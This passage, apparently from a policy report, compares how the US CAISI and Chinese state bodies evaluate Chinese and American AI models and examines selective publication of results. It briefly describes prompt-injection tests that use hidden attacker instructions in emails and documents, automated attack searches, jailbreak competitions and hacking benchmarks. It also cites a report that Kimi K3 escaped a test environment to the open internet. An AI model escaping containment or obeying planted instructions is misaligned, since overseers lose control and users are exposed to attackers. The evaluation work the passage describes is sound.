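Three other estimates cover similar ground, though none of them measures quite what CAISI did.

Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model with the best American one for each day since 2023, using an index that combines many benchmarks. As of the beginning of 2026, the Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

A second analysis by Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, from January to May 2026. The best open models were four months behind on average. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

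*How far behind are open models?* also compares open models with closed ones, but separates public benchmarks from private ones. For each benchmark, it sets a series of threshold scores, usually five points apart, and measures how long open models took to reach each one after the first closed model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The results were about the same for Chinese open models alone.

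| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro and the American model of equal ability | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and the American model of equal ability | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 or 6 months, depending on the rule |
| Open and closed models on private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
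| Open and closed models on public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |

Some of the disagreement arises because the testers measure the lag from different dates. CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch counts from the last day on which the best American model was no better than the Chinese one. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 stayed at or near the top until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. If V4 Pro equals GPT-5, its lag is eight months by CAISI's method and about five by Epoch's.

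*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag from when the first closed model reaches a score, so its results are the most comparable with CAISI's. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is at the low end of the paper's range for private benchmarks and above its range for public ones. CAISI's suite mixes the two, so the estimate is reasonable and gives no sign that CAISI exaggerated the lag.

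The private estimate may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have inflated its models' scores. But the authors suspect that the lag on real work is even larger, because the big closed developers probably have more varied data and more business customers, and focus less on benchmark scores. Their estimate isn't fully independent of Epoch's, since almost all of their data came from Epoch.

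Testers disagree more about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, where the gap widens, with an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, where it stays roughly constant. But *How far behind are open models?* also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, and Epoch found a slight increase for open models, from three months to four.

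CAISI's own estimate of the lag then fell to six months with GLM-5.2 in July. Part of this fall may come from a change in the tests. CAISI added ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, and its July report no longer lists ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. On the eight benchmarks in both reports, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond and within about 2 points of it on the other seven. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it had matched with V4 Pro. If the change of benchmarks affected the result, it probably favoured GLM-5.2. CAISI could check this by recalculating V4 Pro's lag with the July benchmarks.

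### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). The technology site TNW reported that the model was first on a leaderboard for building web pages within a day and came third on Artificial Analysis's general index. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment that put it well below the leading models.

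These results don't contradict one another, because the two governments tested only hacking, and a model can be excellent at designing web pages but mediocre at hacking. Their assessment therefore doesn't refute Moonshot's broader claim. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

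The joint test is a weaker check on CAISI than a separate British test would be, because the two institutes shared their methods. The completion counts are also uncertain, because each model made only ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt, and the two best American models completed it in six and seven. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as one against six about 6 per cent of the time. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of a gap, because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

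Scores can also change between reports. CAISI's July report scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, while the later joint assessment gave it 24 per cent without explaining the increase. A change of set-up could have caused the difference, which favoured the Chinese model.

### Cost and resistance to hijacking

CAISI has published several findings that favour Chinese models. In September 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but by May 2026 it had found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, based on tasks that both could solve. Depending on the benchmark, V4 Pro ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive.

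List prices alone would not have shown this. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75, but it charged less for output and for input it had already stored. CAISI measured the total cost of finishing a task, which is what a buyer pays. It left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons, so the comparison doesn't cover two of the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst.

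The hijacking results changed even more. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American ones to obey an attacker, and this became one of its most quoted results. In July 2026, CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place, CAISI picked whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best on GLM-5.2 in practice runs, then tried it on new examples, where none of the attacks worked.

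CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, so CAISI publicized a favorable result that the company hadn't claimed. A tester that wanted to portray all Chinese models as insecure could easily have avoided this by running only this second test and reporting only the comparison with American models.

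Attackers may still be able to hijack GLM-5.2 despite its perfect score. Z.ai could have trained the model to resist publicly known attacks. NIST describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

### Hosted American services and self-hosted Chinese models

CAISI's safeguard tests are the most open to criticism. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, although less often than other Chinese models. CAISI used only prompts, so these results are a lower bound on what a determined person could get out of GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, while the Chinese models had none, so the difference could come from training, the filters, or both.

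Hartford's complaint about the 2025 report, that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with more open models, applies more strongly to the safeguard tests of July 2026. The 2025 report at least included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The 2026 tests included only closed American models and only open Chinese ones, though Google had released an open-weight model, Gemma 4, that April. Nobody can therefore use the results to separate the effect of country from that of release type.

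CAISI's reply, that it tested each model as people would deploy it, should satisfy a company choosing between GPT-5.5 and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, but not a legislator who wants to know whether Chinese developers are more careless than American ones, because an American open-weight model would have no filters either. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with other open-weight models when it reported the hijacking results, but it compared "US" models with "PRC" ones when it reported the biology results. Those labels suggest a difference between countries, when the difference in the biology results may come from the type of release.

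CAISI could solve most of this problem with two more tests. It could run an American open-weight model, such as Gemma 4, on CAISI's own servers and ask it the same biology questions, then ask GLM-5.2 those questions through Z.ai's hosted service. If Gemma 4 answered about as often as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's service refused about as often as GPT-5.5, the type of release would explain the gap.

### Tests of political slant

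CAISI measures censorship by counting how often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them when asked in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American business that uses Kimi in English would therefore see much less censorship than one that uses it in Chinese. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results, and Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department about their absence.

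An independent test in October 2026 produced similar but more complicated results. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of questions about China and scored their answers from −1 (least favourable to the Chinese government) to +1 (most favourable). The score covers opinions as well as facts, so it is broader than CAISI's count of talking points.

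The six models with the most pro-China answers were all Chinese, which supports CAISI's general finding. But the Chinese and American models overlapped a lot. Three American models gave more pro-China answers than Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when asked in Chinese, although the effect was much larger for Chinese models.

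Ozerov also found that the results depended heavily on the method. Telling a model that an American company was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. Requiring yes-or-no answers changed some results substantially, and models more often reasoned about what response the tester expected. A tester could therefore make a Chinese model look more or less censored by asking about the same subjects in a different language or format.

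Like CAISI, Ozerov asked only about China, so the American models' views of their own country went untested.

### What officials made of the results

Howard Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates", with DeepSeek "trailing far behind", was true of some of the results in the 2025 report. In hacking, GPT-5 led V3.1 by 33 points on Cybench, but the two were almost level in general knowledge, and V3.1 beat one of the two American companies in the comparison in mathematics. Lutnick was more precise in a post on X, quoted by Tom's Hardware, which said that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering". He also warned in the post against letting adversaries "control AI", but none of the results that NIST announced measured such control.

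News coverage made the American lead look more complete than CAISI had found. NIST had announced that the best American model won on almost every benchmark and that one American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models outperformed DeepSeek's in all tests and that the American models cost about 35 per cent less.

CAISI's next four reports were more restrained. None includes a statement from a cabinet member, and CAISI acknowledged more uncertainty, writing for example that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. If political pressure shaped the presentation of the 2025 report, it had less visible effect on the later ones.

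Other officials found it more useful to stress how good Chinese models were. The day after Kimi K3's release, David Sacks called its first place on the web-page leaderboard "concerning" and warned that America could lose the AI race. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes how he used this to argue for lighter rules on American developers. Six days later, the joint assessment gave a less alarming result, at least for hacking. The leaderboard Sacks relied on doesn't measure hacking, and he spoke before the government's own testers had published anything.

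In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee listed the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models as one reason that American businesses were adopting them. Fourteen months earlier, Lutnick had presented DeepSeek's weakness as a reason to avoid foreign AI, whereas the committee treated the models' growing strength as a reason for concern. Both assessments could have been right when they were made, since Chinese models improved a great deal in between. But the policy conclusion was much the same, which suggests that a more accurate estimate of how far Chinese models lagged would not have changed it.

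The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A developer could indeed hide a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances. But if officials accept a bad test result as proof of danger and dismiss a good one because the danger may be hidden, no CAISI result could count in a Chinese model's favour.

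## Which findings are published and who decides

*Selective publication* means releasing some findings and withholding others in a way that misleads the public, even when each released finding is accurate. For example, a government might test ten American models and ten Chinese ones and find a serious flaw in four of each. If it publishes every report on the Chinese models and none on the American ones, the public will know of four flawed Chinese models and no flawed American ones. Repeating the published tests would not expose this, because the results would come out the same.

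Since 2025, CAISI has published separate evaluations only of Chinese models, although it also tests American ones. How strongly this suggests bias depends on why it hasn't published separate evaluations of the American models.

### When silence is bad news

The economist Paul Milgrom argued in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that a sceptical audience can make hiding information pointless. He considered a salesman who knows how good a product is and can stay silent about it but can't lie. The same reasoning applies to a tester that gives an American model a safety score from 0 to 100 and wants the public to think well of it.

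Suppose that all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely. If testers never published anything, the public would assume an average score of 50, so any tester with a higher score would do better to publish. The public would then learn that unpublished scores are below 50, or 25 on average. Now a tester with a score of 40 gains by publishing, which lowers the average unpublished score further. This continues until only a tester with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing, so the public should assume that an unpublished score is zero.

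The argument requires the public to know that the tester has a result and is free to release it. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why company managers may withhold bad news when investors lack this kind of knowledge. Sometimes a manager has no news, and investors can't distinguish that manager from one who is hiding something, so they don't assume the worst when a manager stays silent.

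Let *q* be the probability that the tester has nothing it can release, whatever the model's score. The tester publishes scores above some cutoff *t* and hides the rest. At the cutoff, publishing and staying silent must leave the same impression, so *t* has to equal the average score that the public expects when it hears nothing. For scores from 0 to 100, this gives

*t* = 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

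| Chance that the tester has nothing it can release (*q*) | Scores it can hide |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1% | Below 9 |
| 25% | Below 33 |
| 64% | Below 44 |

If the tester has a 25 per cent chance of having nothing to release, the average score in those cases is 50. In another quarter of cases, the tester hides a score below 33, and these scores average about 17. The average across both groups is 33, which matches the cutoff below which the tester hides scores. Even a 1 per cent chance of having nothing to release lets the tester hide the worst 9 per cent of scores.

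A secrecy rule has the same effect, even when everyone knows that a test took place. If the rule covers a quarter of results for reasons unrelated to the score, the tester can hide every score below 33. Half of the unpublished results are then secret under the rule and half are low scores the tester chose to hide, and outsiders can't tell which are which. If the rule kept every result secret, the public would learn less, but nobody could mistake the published results for a fair sample, because there wouldn't be any.

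Dye's investors allow for concealment, so their estimates are right on average. Real readers may overlook unpublished reports. They would then think too well of American models if the tester hid bad results about them, and too badly of Chinese models if it hid good ones. Good results are harder to keep hidden when a Chinese model is open-weight, because outsiders can test it themselves.

### How the White House gained control of the centre

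In 2026 the White House gained more control over CAISI, mostly through steps that journalists revealed. On 24 April The Washington Post reported that the White House had removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall, an adviser in the Commerce Department, replaced him.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's new testing agreements with three American developers on 5 May. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing them before the end of the month, without explanation. The centre kept testing models, so the agreements seem to have remained in force, but the deletion made it harder for outsiders to learn what the developers had agreed to. If an agreement lets a developer block a report, readers need to know that to interpret the report's absence.

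On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

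Axios reported on 20 July that Fall had resigned after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Others suspected that the White House had forced Fall out, as well as Burns, though the evidence that he was forced out is much stronger for Burns. In an August letter, Representative Ro Khanna wrote in one place that Fall had resigned and in another that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

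It still hadn't done so in November. By then The Information had reported the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters, a White House official told the site that the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former government officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

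Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Others expected the centre to gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. The changes gave the White House more opportunity to interfere with reports, but they are not evidence that it changed a finding. An informal arrangement would make interference harder to prove, because there may be no written record of who held back a report or why.

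### What the centre has published

The table lists the centre's published evaluations of named models, including two from its time as the US AI Safety Institute. It leaves out guidance on how to run tests.

| Published | Model | Developer's country | Joint test with Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | United States | Yes |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | United States | Yes |
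| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | No |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | No |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | No |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | China | Yes |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | No |

Both reports on American models date from the Biden administration. All six evaluations since Howard Lutnick re-established the centre in June 2025 are of Chinese models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no newer evaluation of a named model.

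By early May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports covering seven models. It's unclear whether CAISI counts each model as one evaluation or whether the total goes back to 2024, but either way more than 30 evaluations remained unpublished. Some were of unreleased models, which CAISI could hardly have tested without the developers' help. Since its known agreements are with American companies, many of the unpublished results are probably about American models.

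The public does learn something about American models from the reports on Chinese models, which use American ones for comparison. Developers can also publish what the centre finds. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had discovered in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and said it had fixed them. But developers choose which findings to publish, and OpenAI had more reason to mention two flaws it had already fixed than it would have had to mention one it couldn't fix.

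### The pause in June and the reports in July

CAISI seems to have disobeyed the June instruction. It finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out the following week. In September CAISI published a report on GLM-5.3, in which it assessed the model's hacking abilities, as Fasano and colleagues noted.

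There are at least three ways to reconcile these reports with the instruction:

- The pause was short and had ended by the middle of July. The Journal did describe it as temporary. However, the administration was still working on its testing framework, which it didn't finish until August.
- The pause applied only to American models, or to models that developers had shared in confidence. Officials were reportedly worried about models such as Anthropic's Mythos.
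- The White House allowed some reports case by case. It might have found the Kimi K3 assessment especially hard to stop, because the British institute could have published its own results.

No public document shows which explanation is correct. Under both the second and the third, the government could publish results on Chinese models and hold back results on American ones. But the June instruction can't have created the imbalance in the table, because by then the centre hadn't published a separate evaluation of an American model for a year and a half. At most, the instruction prevented the centre from correcting the imbalance.

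Without the Journal's story, the publication dates would have given an outsider no reason to think that anyone had told the centre to pause. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but at least four months had passed between the two reports before that. Dye's investors have the same problem when they can't tell a manager with no news from one with bad news.

The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This can't be true of the whole period since June, though no new results on a named model had appeared for seven weeks. The centre did publish guidance later that month. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) The centre also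 published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. These documents may help other testers, but they don't show how dangerous a particular American model is.

### What the security reason covers

The administration has a serious argument for secrecy. A report that explains how testers got past a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for attackers. If the model is a hosted service with millions of users, criminals could exploit the flaw before the developer fixed it. Attackers could learn even from a short summary which model to use for a particular job. And if the model is unreleased, a foreign intelligence service could use a report on its abilities to decide which company is worth stealing from.

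The classified testing process in the June executive order would avoid these dangers. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has only a consultative role in this process. According to Budd (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when the government may share the assessments with developers and researchers. An American company might therefore not see the government's full assessment of its own model.

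Security could explain why all the recent reports concern Chinese models. Once a Chinese company has released a model's weights, attackers can find its weaknesses themselves. A government report then gives attackers little new information, but it warns hospitals and businesses that might otherwise have trusted the model. A report on an unreleased American model could help attackers by revealing weaknesses they had no way to discover. An unbiased tester following a sensible secrecy rule could therefore end up publishing reports only on Chinese models.

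This explanation is less convincing for American models already on sale. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI published the scores of the most capable American models on the same hacking tests. If those scores were safe to publish as a comparison, they would have been equally safe in a report about the American models.

A flaw becomes less dangerous once the developer has fixed it. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company a set period, commonly 90 days, before they publish the details. AI developers seem able to follow a similar practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic have listed vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their models. A jailbreak may be harder to fix than an ordinary bug, which could justify a longer delay, but hardly a permanent one.

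Security does not justify keeping every fact about a test secret. Once a model is on the market, attackers would gain almost nothing from learning that CAISI had tested it, when it did so, or who decided to withhold the result. If the government listed its completed tests and marked the classified ones, readers could follow Milgrom's recommendation and treat silence about the other results as bad news. Officials could still abuse the classified label, but the public would see each use of it and the name of the official responsible.

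In 2026 the public didn't know the rules. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested records of the government's secret framework for evaluating models and sued to get them. The government sent 132 pages in September, but Marcus wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that it had revealed the framework only "very partly". Without knowing what the rules forbid, readers can't estimate how often the tester has a result it isn't allowed to release, which is *q* in Dye's argument.

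### The objections from Congress

Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June, about two weeks after the Journal's story, and copied in Lutnick. Budd accepted part of the security argument, agreeing that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with models, and he praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that published findings help outside researchers and AI companies find weaknesses. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", which would still leave officials to decide what was possible.

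In a letter to Lutnick, which Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 13 August, Khanna asked for the specific justification for removing the two directors, deleting the web page and blocking the reports. He set a deadline of 1 September. He also cited an outside researcher's report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, and argued that the centre couldn't go without a permanent director at such a time.

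Most of Khanna's other questions were about Chinese models. He asked how the department would prevent incidents like the Kimi K3 escape, how it would measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models, and whether it would test future ones for propaganda. If the department had published more about Chinese models alone, it would have answered much of his letter and made the published record more lopsided.

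The centre last published results on Chinese censorship in December 2025. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, had none. That was more than a month before the Journal reported the June halt, so the dates don't support accounts that treat the end of these results, which Khanna also complained about, as part of the halt.

The omission of findings on Chinese censorship is hard to explain if the administration simply wants to make Chinese models look bad. Such findings are popular with both parties in Congress, and CAISI was supposed to look for them under the AI Action Plan. Security doesn't explain the omission either, since knowing that a chatbot repeats Communist Party talking points doesn't help anyone break into a computer network.

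The centre may have had a more ordinary reason, since its staff is small and models such as Mythos had made hacking a more urgent subject in the spring of 2026. It could also have continued the censorship tests without publishing them, because under the Action Plan it had to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate". Khanna asked whether the centre would test future models for propaganda, but an answer alone wouldn't show whether it already had unpublished results.

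## How Chinese state evaluators treat Chinese and American models

China has no single counterpart to CAISI. Several regulators, academies and state-backed laboratories test models. The official tests that companies must take seriously cover models sold in China, nearly all of which are Chinese. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as the country's AI safety institute, is a network of existing institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation pivotal but think its influence will depend on how it handles obstacles at home and tension abroad.

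### Strict about politics, relaxed about other dangers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether a company may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission, so its officials answer to the party for what chatbots tell people. Companies also have financial reasons to worry about what their products show people. In October 2023, shares in the Chinese AI company iFlytek fell by the daily limit of 10 per cent after a parent complained that its learning tablet had shown children an essay insulting Mao Zedong.

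If an official approves a chatbot that gives politically unacceptable answers, millions of people can see the mistake, whereas wrongly holding back a harmless one delays a company for some time. The official therefore has much more to lose from missing a political fault than from raising a false alarm, and a slight suspicion is enough to justify refusing approval.

The consequences are different for a model that could help someone hack a bank. The danger may stay hidden for years, and investigators may never trace an attack to one model. A warning could also slow an industry the government is trying to expand. In August 2025 China's State Council called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. An official weighing these consequences would want much stronger evidence before warning about hacking than about politics.

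This argument has limits, because criminals with a good hacking model could attack Chinese banks too, and the Ministry of Public Security would have to deal with them. Rivalry between ministries could make testing stricter or more lenient, because finding dangers helps a ministry that wants more authority over AI, while being easy to work with helps one that needs companies to join its testing scheme. The ministries also cooperate. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an account in the translation newsletter ChinAI of a Chinese government think tank's study, lists authors from the think tank, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

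The state's choice of what to test matters more in China because companies test little else. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around China's main AI conference, found that the authorities still concentrate on information security and content, and that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on chip sales make this worse, since laboratories with little computing power have less to spare for testing. This could be true, though they had an obvious interest in saying so.

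Failing to test models for hacking and biological weapons risks is a serious fault, but it is leniency toward Chinese models only if the testers would check American models for those risks.

### The test before public release

Since rules took effect in August 2023, companies have had to assess a chatbot and register it with the CAC before offering it to the Chinese public. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, a technical standard from February 2024, explained how to do the assessment, and a national standard later adopted most of its contents. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, with a minimum number for each.

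| Category | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | 140 |
| Unreliability in specialised services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

The first category includes subversion of the state, separatism, damage to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The standard advises developers to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but its 31 risks do not include a model's ability to help make them.

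The company, or a firm it hires, then draws at least 1,000 questions from the set, and at least 90 per cent of the answers have to be acceptable. In a separate test, the chatbot has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. It also has to answer at least 95 per cent of a set of permissible questions on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything sensitive. CAC officials ask the chatbot their own questions before approving it. The CAC publishes the names of the services it has registered, but not their scores or the names of those it turned down.

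An approved chatbot can therefore have failed up to a tenth of its content questions. Outsiders can't see how many it failed, or whether officials were more lenient with a favoured company. The record includes no American models for comparison, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in mainland China.

ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* explains that companies pass the CAC's tests by training models to give approved answers and by adding keyword filters to the service. The filters don't come with the weights, so people who download a Chinese model get a less censored version than the one officials tested. The CAC's approval is therefore poor evidence of how the downloaded model behaves.

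The test also leaves companies some discretion. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written after visits to several Chinese laboratories, reports that models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss subjects such as human rights than those from Alibaba and DeepSeek. It suggests that company culture explains this better than the CAC does, but calls this a hypothesis that needs more research. If it's right, an American test that finds heavy censorship in a DeepSeek model shouldn't be taken as a measurement of all Chinese models.

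### The industry ministry's voluntary tests

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Chinese companies can register products for testing in June and July, after which CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies that expect a bad result can choose not to register, so a list of certificates probably makes the industry look safer than it is.

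CAICT has still published some unflattering findings about Chinese models. In July 2025 it released safety tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) used as coding assistants. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". CAICT would probably not have put 11 of the 15 in the top two risk categories if it only wanted to promote Chinese AI.

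But ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. CAICT's later research report states that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200 per cent when it was attacked, but doesn't name the model. The government and the developer can use such a finding to fix the problem. A hospital choosing a coding assistant can't use it to avoid the worst product, so anonymity protects sales without anyone having to change a score.

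CAICT did name DeepSeek in at least one case. CAICT and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 per cent of R1's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new kind of content security risk. This finding was about content, but one example is too few to show that CAICT is more willing to embarrass a company over content than over security.

None of this testing has to continue once a model is on the market. In an interview recommended by ChinAI, Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan explains that the rules for the most advanced models rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government, and don't require regular attempts to break the models' safeguards.

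Another of the ministry's bodies, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, will produce the benchmark that the ministry announced in July 2026. Chen reports that the centre considers existing frameworks inadequate, although CAICT had been running one for two years. The new benchmark will combine automated stress tests with human supervision and is meant to reduce false statements, data leaks and jailbreaks.

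Its 31 risks fall into five categories, the same numbers as in the 2024 standard, so the centre is probably automating tests for that list. Common tests would make scores easier to compare than when each company writes its own questions, but would add little information about hacking or weapons risks. The notice inviting companies and experts to help appeared on a Monday, and applications were due the next day. The short deadline would have suited companies already in touch with the centre.

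### Shanghai's tests of both countries' models

The best evidence about bias comes from state-backed researchers who have tested Chinese and American models together. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models itself and exists mainly to support China's AI industry, so it would seem to have strong reasons to favour Chinese models.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered eight Chinese models, nine American models and one French model. The researchers tested for seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and self-replication. For each danger, they defined a yellow line, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and a red line, beyond which its developer should stop developing or releasing it.

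No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. On biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. The overall conclusions group the risks by zone rather than by the models' country of origin. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, described the findings as similar to those of Western laboratories.

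The laboratory also measured general ability. An American model came first on seven of the 11 benchmarks in its results table and a Chinese model on two, with ties on the others. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 62.9 on programming olympiad problems, compared with 47.9 for DeepSeek's R1-0528, the best Chinese model on that test. On GPQA-Diamond, the laboratory gave R1-0528 a score of 69.7, the same as DeepSeek's older and simpler V3. DeepSeek had reported 81 for R1-0528. This 11-point gap, which puts a Chinese model at a disadvantage, is too large to be chance on 198 questions, so the laboratory probably tested R1-0528 under worse conditions than DeepSeek had.

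The choice of American models may have made the conclusions too reassuring, which would favour American developers. The laboratory tested o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their developers had already released the stronger o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for hacking therefore didn't cover the strongest American models of the time. Cost is a likely reason for the choice, and the laboratory also used small versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

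Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), a February 2026 update, tested eight Chinese models and five American ones. This time the American models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the best available. The update also made the hacking tests harder, with 32 simulated environments. Models with better general reasoning did better at the hacking challenges, but all the models failed at tasks that needed long planning.

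The update included no models from DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, although DeepSeek had released V3.2 about two months before the laboratory stopped testing. The laboratory had tested two DeepSeek models in 2025 and tested Chinese models from six other companies in 2026, which makes it less likely that it left DeepSeek out to shield it. The update also covered only five of the original seven dangers and left out biological and chemical weapons, on which the first report had been unable to give reassurance.

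### Beijing's safety ranking

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, a second group (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 American and Chinese models directly. The researchers work mainly at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They tested the models on 94 categories of risk, from privacy to loss of human control, and also attacked them with five kinds of jailbreak. None of the benchmark's six headings for harmful content concerns loyalty to the Communist Party.

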